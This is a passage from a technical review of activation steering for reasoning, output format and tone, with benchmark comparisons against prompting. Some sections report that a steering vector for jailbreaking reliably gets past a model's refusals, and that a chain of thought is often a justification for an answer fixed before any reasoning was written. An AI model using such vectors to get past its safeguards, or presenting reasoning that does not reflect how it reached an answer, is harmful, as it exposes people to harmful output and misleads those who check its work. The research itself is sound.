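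In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding a vector only at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully trained one. At that layer, a vector can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, as in Anchor Words Tuning. This vector promoted the token "To" most, and on 1,000 test prompts nearly all of this effect was on the first token of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no vector, raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

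In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the word was "Step" and the gain was smaller. When the model always chose its most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector did worse because it doesn't adjust to its position in the answer and keeps disturbing later tokens, as Xie's "Since" feature did.

The opening word explains much less at other layers. The vector for Qwen's second-to-last layer gave a larger gain. It also promoted "To", but later in the answer it made more likely words for work in progress, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution". This may stop the model from finishing too early. Vectors at all the earlier layers changed the final activations in similar ways (cosine similarities of at least 0.75), while the last layer's vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 with them.

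Xie steered at layer 31 of 42. These results suggest that a vector added there can affect more than the choice of a word, but Xie's vector apparently didn't. One possible reason is that training rewards whatever leads to a correct answer, while an average only records how two sets of prompts differ just before the answer starts.

### Steering once, through the attention cache

If most of the effect happens at the start, there is no need to repeat the edit at every token. Belitsky and colleagues edit the model once, after it has read the prompt. They change the stored key and value of a single token in every layer:

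K′ = K + c_k·S_k, and V′ = V + c_v·S_v

where S_k and S_v are differences in means for the keys and values, and c_k and c_v are their strengths. Attention carries the change to later tokens, but the change can't build up from layer to layer, because the model doesn't process stored keys and values again. The method also costs almost nothing. Generation took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as without steering, compared with 15 for ordinary steering at every token.

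They tested this on six instruction-tuned models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. The "prompt" column is for adding "Let's think step by step", and ordinary steering is Contrastive Activation Addition. Averaging their accuracies over the six models gives:

| Questions | No steering | Prompt | Ordinary steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 49.1% | 50.9% | 49.6% | 49.1% |
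| ARC-Challenge (science) | 59.9% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 65.9% | 68.2% | 66.3% | 67.5% |

On average, cache steering did not improve results on maths, where step-by-step working should matter most. It beat the prompt in only 13 of 24 model-by-model comparisons. It lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 156 tokens to 297 but did not make them more accurate on GSM8K. Unlike Xie's base model, these models probably write out their working for maths problems anyway, which left little room for improvement.

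The results on Llama-3.1-70B were better. On part of the MATH benchmark, cache steering raised accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the prompt lowered it to 62.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, cache steering and the prompt each raised accuracy from 40.4% to 44.9%, and together they raised it to 48.0%.

The same method can steer a model's style of reasoning. With vectors from examples in five styles, a 360-million-parameter model used numbered steps in 95% of its answers, if-then chains in 95% and analogies in 90%, but labelled deductions in only 15%. An answer could have the right form and still be poorly reasoned. When asked what happens when a planet starts to spin faster, the model steered toward analogies began "Just like Earth, planets with higher rotation rates tend to have more massive cores", which doesn't answer the question.

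### Optimising each activation

Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, replace the fixed vector with a new search at each token. They first sampled Mistral-7B's answers to GSM8K training problems and had GPT-4 separate the correct answers with explicit steps from the direct or irrelevant ones. They then trained a small neural network for each layer on 2,000 pairs of these answers. Each network takes an activation h and gives the probability f(h) that it comes from a correct, step-by-step answer.

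When f(h) is below 0.5 during a later run, the method looks for a nearby activation that the classifier rates higher. It tries to maximise

log f(h) − λ·½‖h − h₀‖²

where h₀ is the original activation. The first term pulls h toward worked answers. The second, weighted by λ, penalises moving away from h₀, as in Anchor Words Tuning. The search moves h in small steps uphill on this score, with some random noise, and stops when f(h) passes 0.9 or after 200 steps. The steps get smaller as f(h) approaches 0.9, so an activation that is nearly there moves only a little. Each step needs the gradient of the small classifier only, which is much cheaper than a pass through the language model, though the search can run at half of the layers for every token.

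Here is the accuracy on GSM8K, next to steering with a difference in means and with the weights of a linear classifier:

| Base model | No steering | Difference in means | Linear classifier | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.3% | 13.4% | 15.9% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 21.6% | 23.6% | 26.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 49.3% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 51.3% |
| Phi-1.5 | 5.7% | 5.4% | 6.5% | 6.7% |

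Across four models and eight question sets, the method did best in 28 of 32 cases. Its largest gain was on MultiArith, another set of maths problems, where it raised Gemma-7B's score from 30.6% to 45.1%. It also worked on models other than Mistral, although Mistral had written all the training answers.

The rival methods all ran at a strength of 1, which puts them at a disadvantage because probe vectors and differences in means can need very different strengths. Wang, Ma and Xu did vary the strength for the linear classifier in a separate test, and its best result was still worse than that of their own method. They tested no prompt or opening word, which is a more serious gap. After Xie's result, the obvious comparison is the opening word "First", which added 36 points on Gemma-2-9B.

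The method also did not reliably produce a chain of thought. GPT-4o scored Mistral's answers from 0 (no reasoning) to 1 (detailed reasoning), and the average score at the standard setting was 0.25.

### Checking and backtracking in reasoning models

Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek's R1, write long chains of thought without any steering, so researchers have moved on to controlling what the chains contain. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) worked with smaller open models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They used GPT-4o to label each part of 500 chains by its function, such as drawing a conclusion, recalling a fact, testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking (dropping one approach for another).

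The vector for backtracking is the average activation on backtracking passages minus the overall average, much like mean-centring. Venhoff and colleagues included the token just before each passage, where the model is about to backtrack. To choose a layer, they used gradients to estimate how much adding each candidate vector would change the next token. They skipped early layers where the vector mostly matched particular words.

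On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing made each behaviour more common, and subtracting them made it rarer. The tests measured how much of the text showed each behaviour, not whether the answers improved. A model that writes "wait" more often may not catch more mistakes. *ChainSearch* (2026) similarly argues that vectors for reflection and for switching approach represent those behaviours rather than correctness, though they can raise accuracy indirectly.

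These vectors seem to do more than promote a word. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a backtracking vector from a base model increased backtracking when added to the version trained to reason, although the vector did not promote words associated with backtracking in the vocabulary check. Vectors from later layers did promote such words but steered less well.

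### Making the reasoning shorter

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, and much of their length is unnecessary checking. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) steer toward brevity. For 50 problems, they paired the model's own long solution with a terse one by GPT-4o. For a problem about adding three polynomials, the long solution took 603 tokens and the short one 251. They subtracted the activation at the end of each long solution from the one at the end of its short counterpart, averaged the differences, and added the resulting vector at every token.

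Steering with this vector shortened reasoning on GSM8K by up to 67% with no loss of accuracy. It also made QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, write about half as much on GSM8K and MATH-500. The vector came from 50 problems in the same benchmarks used for testing, so it may work less well on other questions.

Azizi and colleagues also derive a limit on the strength γ. They require that the edit change the next-token probabilities by no more than ε, measured as KL divergence, a standard distance between two sets of probabilities. If the model responds to the edit in a nearly straight line, their formula reduces to

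γ = 2√ε / a

where a is how far the scores of all tokens move, taken together, per unit of strength. With their ε of 0.001, the scores may move by a total of about 0.06, which can change the odds between any two words by at most 9%. If the limit holds in practice, the shorter reasoning comes from a great many small nudges. The formula doesn't count the effect of earlier edited tokens, however, which also reach the current one through attention.

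Other methods differ mainly in what they count as long and short reasoning. SEAL, for instance, treats steps that carry out the solution as the target and steps that reflect or change approach as the source. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using only the points where the model shows the behaviour again in most repeated runs, since a single "wait" may occur by chance.

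*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single steering vector with a small network. The method, FlowSteer, trains this network on pairs of activations from long and short reasoning to predict which way to move from any point on the line between the two. At run time, it moves each activation in small steps along the predicted directions, so different activations can take different paths. In the best case, FlowSteer was 6 points more accurate than the next-best method and used 14.5% fewer tokens. Training was sensitive to how the data was scaled because a few values in each activation are very large, and with ordinary scaling accuracy fell to nearly zero.

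*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that pushing a model away from overthinking without a defined target can make it think too little.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) measured how this depends on problem difficulty. The steering vector came from a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko took 35 places in one solution where the next paragraph starts with a word like "Wait" or "But". The description of the activation at each place ends with a guess at what comes next. Vitenko replaced the guess with a continuation of the solution, turned both versions back into activations, and averaged the differences to get the vector. During later runs, the method adds this vector only at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens.

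On Qwen3-1.7B, the vector cut the tokens used on GSM8K by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On the harder MATH-500, it cut tokens by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, more than the 2-point loss Vitenko had set beforehand as acceptable. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size up to 235 billion parameters.

Many checks are unnecessary. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, the model had already reached the right answer before 43% of the paragraphs that began with doubt, and the check left the answer unchanged in 97% of those cases. But a fixed vector suppresses useful checks too. One of the 35 places used to build it was a useful check, which detected that the model had calculated an area as 624 when the problem gave 288.

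Vitenko could predict fairly well from the activations whether a useful check was about to start, but two attempts to spare the useful checks did not improve the trade-off between length and accuracy. Counting words like "Wait" is also an unreliable measure of checking, because the count covers only English and the steered 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts on hard problems.

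### Answers that exist before the reasoning

The discussion so far assumes that a model reaches its answer through the written steps. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this assumption in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written any reasoning, and computed the difference between the mean activations for questions it went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". They used this difference as a direction to predict the model's answers to new questions.

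The table averages their results over the five models. The prediction score (AUC) is the chance that a random "yes" question ranks above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the last two columns, they took correct answers and either deleted the reasoning or replaced it with similar reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Prediction score | Answer changes if steps deleted | Answer changes if steps wrong |
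|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social norms | 86% | 86% | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 72% | 82% | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

For the first two kinds of question, the answer was almost perfectly predictable in advance, and the steps added little or no accuracy. An early answer can still change, though, since wrong steps altered 68% of the answers about anachronisms.

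The results for logical deduction are less consistent. The low prediction score and the gain in accuracy suggest that the models work out the answer while writing, as Cox and colleagues conclude. Yet deleting the reasoning steps changed only 6% of the answers. Perhaps the models can also solve many of these puzzles directly from the question when they answer.

Being able to predict the answer from the direction doesn't show that the model has settled on one, because the direction might just reflect something in the question that correlates with that answer. Cox and colleagues therefore steered the model along this direction while it reasoned. This changed answers more often than random vectors of the same length did, for every model and task. The random vectors also changed some answers, with the rate approaching 50% at high strengths, as expected if the model was guessing.

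The steered reasoning went wrong in two ways. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support the new answer. For example, one model steered toward calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible stated that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the steps were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. In a sample of 200 changed answers, a judge model found 47 with only the first fault, 40 with only the second, and 108, more than half, with both.

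The edit also covered the final answer's tokens, so it may partly have pushed the model directly to "yes" or "no". Stopping the edit just before the answer would settle this, but Cox and colleagues leave that test to later work. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason, the answers were harder to predict for three of the four kinds of question, and steering hardly changed the answers. Reasoning models may depend more on what they write, though one model is weak evidence for this.

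A vector that makes a model show its steps doesn't ensure that the model used them to reach its answer. Deleting or altering the steps tests this more directly than reading them. The steps evidently help on GSM8K, where Gemma-2-9B got more than twice as many problems right when it wrote them. On questions about social norms, they made no difference to average accuracy, and someone who reads them to check an answer may be reading a justification for something the model would have said anyway.

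## Enforcing several properties at once

A company might want its chatbot to answer in German, formally and briefly. The obvious way to steer for all three is to add up their vectors:

h′ = h + α₁·v₁ + α₂·v₂ + α₃·v₃

This often works worse than steering for any one of the properties alone.

### Why summed vectors interfere

Suppose u = (1, 0) is the direction for a concise style and v = (−0.6, 0.8) is the direction for an expert one. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.6, so they point partly in opposite directions. Suppose also that each style needs a push of 5 along its direction. Adding 5u + 5v moves an activation by (2, 4), which is only 2 along each direction, because each vector cancels more than half of the other's push. If v were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the move would be (8, 4), which is 8 along each direction and may oversteer. Each style gets exactly 5 only if the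 vectors are at right angles.

Vectors from real models can point partly in the same direction or partly in opposite directions. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared vectors for conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine similarity was −0.45 between concise and expert, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. If both unit-length vectors in a pair are added at strength 5, the total push along each one is 2.75 for the first pair and 7.3 for the second.

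Higher strengths can make up for the cancellation, but they also increase the total push. In the example with −0.6, both strengths have to rise to 12.5. The combined move is then (5, 10), with a length of about 11.2, more than twice what one style needs by itself. The total grows even when the vectors are at right angles, since four pushes of 5 have a combined length of 10. The vectors' own lengths also matter, because an unscaled sum mostly follows the longest vector. Ghasemi and colleagues found that some trait vectors were up to 2.8 times as long as others at the same layer.

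Each edit also changes the activation that the next edit starts from. Stolfo and colleagues' rule, for example, moves an activation to a reference mean. If the mean is 5 for both styles and the activation starts at (0, 0), the edit for u moves it to (5, 0), which projects to −3 on v. The edit for v then adds 8v, giving (0.2, 6.4). This projects to 5 on v but only 0.2 on u, so the edit for v has undone almost all of the edit for u. If the order were reversed, the edit for u would undo almost all of the edit for v.

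Constant steering at a single layer doesn't have this problem, because the order of addition makes no difference. Order does matter across layers, because the layers in between respond to the changed activation. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) point out in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* that a vector added at layer 11 is applied to unusual activations if layer 10 has already been edited.

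### Different vectors at different layers

Van der Weij and colleagues tried both options on Llama 2 7B Chat, with vectors for five behaviours including short-sightedness, wealth-seeking and agreeableness. They first merged the five vectors into one, in eight ways (summed or averaged, weighted or not, added or subtracted). Only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction, and some behaviours moved the wrong way. They then added each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking responded about as well as when steered alone, but agreeableness was unstable and moved the wrong way at low strengths.

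Stolfo and colleagues therefore also kept their vectors separate. They steered Phi-3 for two instructions at a time, applying each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. One experiment combined the format instructions with a length instruction. The other combined lowercase with leaving out a particular word, which meant adding one vector and subtracting another in the same run. Steering improved compliance with both instructions in both experiments. However, this was a small test on one model, and writing in lowercase doesn't conflict with leaving out a word. The researchers expected conflicting instructions to be harder.

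A larger test had mixed results. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined vectors for output language, conciseness and jailbreaking (complying with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse). They used four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and added each vector at a layer that suited it. The language and jailbreaking vectors together beat a written prompt on all four models when results were averaged over the languages, but the language and conciseness vectors together generally did worse than the prompt.

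The first result provides little evidence about formatting, because models trained to refuse harmful requests tend to ignore a prompt that tells them to comply. Prompting is a serious competitor only for language plus conciseness, where it beat steering. One steered answer about vaccination, which the paper presents as a success, contains two grammatical errors in the phrase "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit".

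Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular. The language and jailbreaking vectors were nearly perpendicular, while the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly at late layers. But language steering worked best at early layers and conciseness steering at middle ones, so it isn't clear that an overlap at late layers explains much about how well the two combine.

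### Gates that learn to work together

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep the directions fixed and train only the strengths. Each property has one direction d per layer, a difference in means scaled to length 1, and the method steers at every layer. A gate computes the strength from the current activation:

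α = w·h + b, and h′ = h + α·d

This gate comes from *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. It resembles the one in Prompt Steering Replacement but has no ReLU, so α can be negative and the edit can push away from the property at some tokens. If w is zero, the strength is always b, which is constant steering.

Training has two stages. The first trains the gates for each property separately, on 60 example answers that show the property. It adjusts w and b to make those answers more probable, with an added penalty:

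loss = prediction loss + λ × average of (α − α*)²

Here α* is the constant strength that worked best for that model, such as 0.5 for Llama models and 10 for Gemma models, whose activations are roughly 20 times as long. The penalty keeps the gates close to α*. Without it, they might shrink toward zero because training feeds the model a finished answer. For example, after a few words of German, the model predicts the next German word well without any steering, but in real use it has to produce those first words itself. Removing the penalty lowered the average score for single properties from 86.6 to 81.9 on Llama-3.1-8B.

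The second stage trains the gates for a particular combination, with all the edits switched on:

h′ = h + α₁·d₁ + α₂·d₂

Joint training starts from the gates of the first stage, drops the penalty and adjusts all the gates together. In the example with u and v, training the gates separately would give each a push of 5 and leave each style with 2, while training them together can find the required push of 12.5. The real directions in this study were mostly nearly at right angles to each other, so Gurgurov and colleagues attributed the difficulty to how the edits interact in the residual stream, which joint training also takes into account.

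They tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 126 pairs, each made up of one of nine languages and one of 14 behaviours. The behaviours were seven opposites, such as formal and informal, or step-by-step reasoning and none. The score is a harmonic mean of the separate scores for language, behaviour and, in most cases, relevance, so one failure costs a lot. An answer set that scores 1, 1 and 0.2 gets 0.43, where an ordinary average would give 0.73. On a scale of 0 to 100, the results were:

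| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| One gate fixed, the other trained to fit it | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant steering | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

The gates scored 17.7 points higher when trained jointly than when trained separately. Joint training also worked for three properties at once, scoring at least 80 on every model. The behaviour vectors came only from English text but still worked in the other languages.

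The gates' lead over prompting on single properties, 84.1 against 80.3 on average, came entirely from safety behaviours. Prompting scored 8.4 on jailbreaking and 15.4 on toxic text, compared with 90.5 and 61.0 for the gates. On style, prompting did better for step-by-step reasoning (95.0 against 87.7), answers without reasoning, humour, seriousness and informality, and the two were level on formality. Someone who wants formal German answers therefore gains much less from the gates than the averages suggest.

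Joint training didn't help with every pair either. For step-by-step reasoning combined with a language on Llama-3.1-8B, jointly trained gates averaged 79.9 and separately trained ones 81.4. For answers without reasoning, the averages were 64.3 and 73.0. Prompting averaged 69.6 on step-by-step reasoning, but this includes an oddly low 26.7 for English. Without English, the joint gates' lead over prompting shrinks from about 10 points to 3. The reasoning score measures only whether steps are visible, not whether they are correct.

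The 49.6 figure may understate how well constant steering can work, because the study applied one strength at every layer, which adds much of the same shift repeatedly. Kang and colleagues instead added each vector at a single well-chosen layer.

Joint training made the gates steer more strongly, and one gate more often added its vector while the other subtracted its own. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average product of two gates' strengths, ignoring signs, rose from 0.08 to 0.46, and the share of tokens and layers where both had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. The model's predictions in its last layers still stayed closer to those of a prompted model than they did with constant steering.

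### What combined steering does to knowledge

Gurgurov and colleagues also gave two steered Llama models four multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy was:

| | One property | Two properties | Three properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 68.1% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| Constant steering | 62.3% | 41.6% | 39.2% |

The unsteered models scored 70.7%, and guessing would score roughly 31%. Combining two constant vectors thus destroyed most of the models' ability on these tests. Jointly trained gates avoided most of this damage, but scores still fell by nearly 7 points, which is a lot to lose for a format or tone that a prompt might achieve.

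### K-Steering and ORBIT

The two rival methods in the comparison avoid adding up separate vectors. K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduced, trains one small neural network to recognise all the properties from an activation. At run time, it computes which small change to the activation would raise the network's scores for the wanted properties and lower them for the unwanted ones:

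h′ = h − α × gradient of (average unwanted score − average wanted score)

One step can therefore combine positive and negative anchoring. Because the network is non-linear, the steering direction depends on the activation. In the original tests on tones and debating styles, K-Steering mostly outperformed constant steering, but the main measure was another classifier applied to the model's activations. A judge model's assessments of the text matched that measure in only 10 of 15 cases, even though Oozeer and colleagues had picked the cases with the largest differences.

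Its score of 43.2 may not be a fair measure of the method, because Gurgurov and colleagues say their version uses a linear classifier. With the loss above, a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the method would reduce to constant steering.

ORBIT needs no training. It gives each property two directions, the mean difference and the main direction in which individual differences vary around that mean, and combines the directions for all properties into one small shared space. At each token, it checks which properties the activation points away from. It rotates the part of the activation inside the shared space toward a mixture of those properties, keeping that part's length, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. An optional push helps when there is little to rotate.

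In Ghasemi and colleagues' own tests on Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT raised the average score for two tones from 5.06 to 5.94 out of 10, while constant steering raised it to 5.72. The gap was larger for pairs of personality traits, where ORBIT scored 4.03 and constant steering scored 2.50. ORBIT may miss some tokens that need steering, because it leaves a token unchanged whenever its projection is above zero, and text without the property can also project above zero.

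### Properties that conflict

None of the tests of gates, K-Steering or ORBIT included JSON. Stolfo and colleagues' experiment did, but their search had found no useful layer for JSON on Phi-3 without a written instruction. JSON may well be harder to combine with other properties than formality is, because one missing quotation mark makes the whole answer invalid, while a slightly informal sentence only lowers a score.

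Some combinations are also impossible whatever the strengths. If a program has to parse the entire reply as JSON, the model can't write a paragraph of reasoning before the opening brace. The simplest solution is to give the reasoning a field of its own:

`{"reason": "4 boxes × 6 eggs = 24", "answer": 24}`

The order of the fields matters because the model writes from left to right and can't use reasoning it hasn't written yet. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on joining the last letters of several words, using a setting that guarantees valid JSON. The model put "answer" before "reason" in every response, so it answered before reasoning. Constrained decoding can prevent this by allowing only "reason" as the first field.

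Reasoning inside JSON can be worse than ordinary reasoning even when the fields are in the right order. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models hard competition maths problems and asked for a JSON object with fields for the known values, the approach, the steps and the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 62.3% to 34.3%, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. A prompt that asked for the same content in prose lowered Haiku's accuracy by only 8 points. Much of Haiku's drop with JSON came from answers that hit the length limit, but GPT-4o-mini's drop remained when Fan allowed four times as many tokens.

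Reasoning in prose first and then writing the JSON recovered most of the loss. In a separate set of runs, it raised Haiku from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini from 37.4% to 56.7%. With reasoning and no JSON, they scored 89.0% and 59.6% respectively. *Constrained Decoding* found a similar pattern on the last-letter task, where prose followed by JSON beat a reasoning field on five of six Qwen models, for example by 91.6% to 77.0% on Qwen3.5-9B. A second, larger model wrote the JSON in that test, which may account for part of the gain.

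*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does both steps in one run. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, then the software switches on constrained decoding for the final object. The trigger can be the token that normally ends the answer, so the JSON begins where the model would have stopped. This added fewer than 15 tokens per answer in *Constrained Decoding*, whereas a second call nearly doubled the token count. The receiving program has to discard the prose and parse only the object.

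The same switch could control steering vectors, though nobody seems to have tested this. Xie's use of a decaying strength showed that a vector for step-by-step reasoning is mainly needed at the start, so it could be off by the time the JSON begins. A vector for German should probably be off by then too, at least for the field names, because a program that looks for a field called "answer" won't find it if the model has named it "Antwort".

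## How the methods compare with each other and with prompting

Few steering papers compare their method with simply asking the model. Of 14 papers reviewed in *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues, 2025), only five included a written instruction as a baseline. For output formats, the most useful comparison comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, who ran steering and prompting on the same IFEval requests with four open models.

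### Format instructions

The table gives the percentage of answers that passed IFEval's checking program. The number in brackets is a judge model's coherence score out of 100, rounded to the nearest whole number. "Prompt" means the request included the written instruction. PSR (Prompt Steering Replacement) learns from prompted answers how strongly to steer each token.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
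|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 (92) | 10.6 (94) | 6.8 (91) | 11.4 (97) |
| Stolfo and colleagues' method | 29.0 (87) | 39.1 (89) | 19.8 (90) | 30.8 (96) |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 (89) | 54.9 (90) | 62.7 (88) | 66.1 (96) |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 (85) | 68.7 (91) | 61.1 (84) | 71.9 (82) |
| Prompt | 72.5 (85) | 66.8 (89) | 61.8 (82) | 85.7 (95) |
| Prompt + Stolfo and colleagues' method | 81.7 (79) | 79.0 (84) | 62.5 (81) | 88.7 (95) |
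| Prompt + constant vector, one layer | 78.9 (83) | 74.2 (87) | 77.6 (77) | 91.5 (94) |
| Prompt + PSR, one layer | 89.8 (82) | 83.2 (85) | 85.5 (76) | 93.1 (95) |

Single-layer PSR beat Stolfo and colleagues' method by 16 to 43 points. It trailed the written instruction by 10 to 20 points on three models and matched it on Mistral-7B. Using both gave the best results, with accuracy 7 to 24 points higher than with the prompt alone and coherence at most 6 points lower.

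The test is small, so small differences in this table mean little. Heyman and Vandeputte reran Stolfo and colleagues' code and got 39.1% on Gemma-2-2B, while the original paper reports 30.1%.

PSR also used more information. Stolfo and colleagues computed their vectors from prompts alone, including prompts whose instruction the model would have ignored. PSR was trained only on finished answers that had passed the same checking program later used to score the test. This is a legitimate way to train, but the gap between the two methods therefore reflects the data as well as the formula.

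Coherence mostly fell as compliance rose, for prompting as well as steering, probably in part because of the formats themselves. For example, one instruction limits the model to a few set answers, which may look confused to a judge when the question is open. The scores also don't measure accuracy, because the judge was told to ignore whether an answer was correct, so they would not reflect the kind of damage that attention methods did to maths problems in JSON.

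On Gemma-2-9B, the all-layer version of PSR scored more than 12 points below prompting on coherence. The version in the table was trained to make the text of prompted answers more probable. Another version, trained to reproduce the prompted activations at every layer, reached almost the same accuracy on that model (71.3%) with a coherence of 95.1. With a single layer, however, imitating the activations gave an accuracy of only 22% to 48%, much lower than imitating the text.

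### Instructions with an argument

Five of the 12 types of instruction take an argument, such as the number of sections, which a single vector can't carry. Without those five types, the ranking changes:

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, one layer | 69.7 | 60.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| PSR, all layers | 78.8 | 77.6 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| Prompt | 67.6 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 85.4 |
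| Prompt + PSR, one layer | 88.8 | 90.9 | 86.8 | 96.6 |

Single-layer PSR now beats prompting on two of the four models, and all-layer PSR beats it on three. Only Gemma-2-9B, the largest model and the best at following written instructions, still does better with a prompt.

If every type counts equally in the averages, we can also use the two tables to work out how each method did on the five types alone. Single-layer PSR passed 47% to 57% of the time, prompting 60% to 86%, and the unsteered models 12% to 23%. A pass rate of about half is surprisingly good for a method that can't take the requested number into account. Presumably many of these instructions only set a minimum, so an answer with plenty of highlighted passages passes whether the user asked for two or three.

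Combining the prompt with single-layer PSR raises the implied figure to 72% to 91%, higher than prompting alone on every model. So steering helps even with instructions it can't fully represent. The prompt supplies the number, and the vector makes the model more likely to act on the instruction at all.

### AxBench

IFEval covers a handful of formats. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, test steering on 500 concepts at a time, which they took from the labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia. A steered model answers ordinary requests, and the answer should work in the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: whether the concept is there, whether the answer addresses the request, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

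score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores zero, as does an answer that only repeats the word "bridge".

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on ten requests, chose the strength that did best on five of them, and scored it on the other five. They did not tune the prompting baseline in this way. GPT-4o-mini wrote one instruction per concept, and they placed it before each request.

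Heyman and Vandeputte later added their own methods. These are the results for edits at layer 20, or at all layers where the table says so, alongside prompting and LoRA fine-tuning:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
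| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The trained vectors and PSR in this table learned to reproduce prompted activations.

On Gemma-2-9B, training a constant vector instead of averaging one raised the score from 0.322 to 0.903. Steering every layer raised it to 1.053, and varying the strength by token added only the last 0.067, for a final score of 1.120. On the smaller model, steering all layers instead of one made the largest difference.

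AxBench's training data may have put the difference in means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain the concept, but Gemma wrote the texts that don't, in answer to different requests. The average difference therefore includes differences in topic and in how the two models write. The trained vectors avoid this because their training compares the same answer with and without the instruction in front of it. The data can't be the whole explanation, since the trained single-layer vector was much less successful on Gemma-2-2B.

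PSR's small lead over prompting also came with lower relevance. On Gemma-2-9B, PSR's average concept score was 1.20 and prompting's was 1.06, but PSR's relevance score was 1.74 against prompting's 1.86. Both differences were larger on Gemma-2-2B, where PSR scored 1.06 for concept and 1.43 for relevance, while prompting scored 0.72 and 1.76. PSR adds the concept to more answers, including some where it interferes with answering.

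Even prompting scores barely half of the possible 2 points, partly because many of the concepts are odd. Fan and colleagues did not use the concept list in their own experiments because it has entries like "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", which hardly fit most requests. AxBench is therefore a fair test of whether a method can insert an arbitrary topic, but a rather indirect test of whether it can produce JSON or direct assertion.

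### Why the sparse autoencoder features did badly

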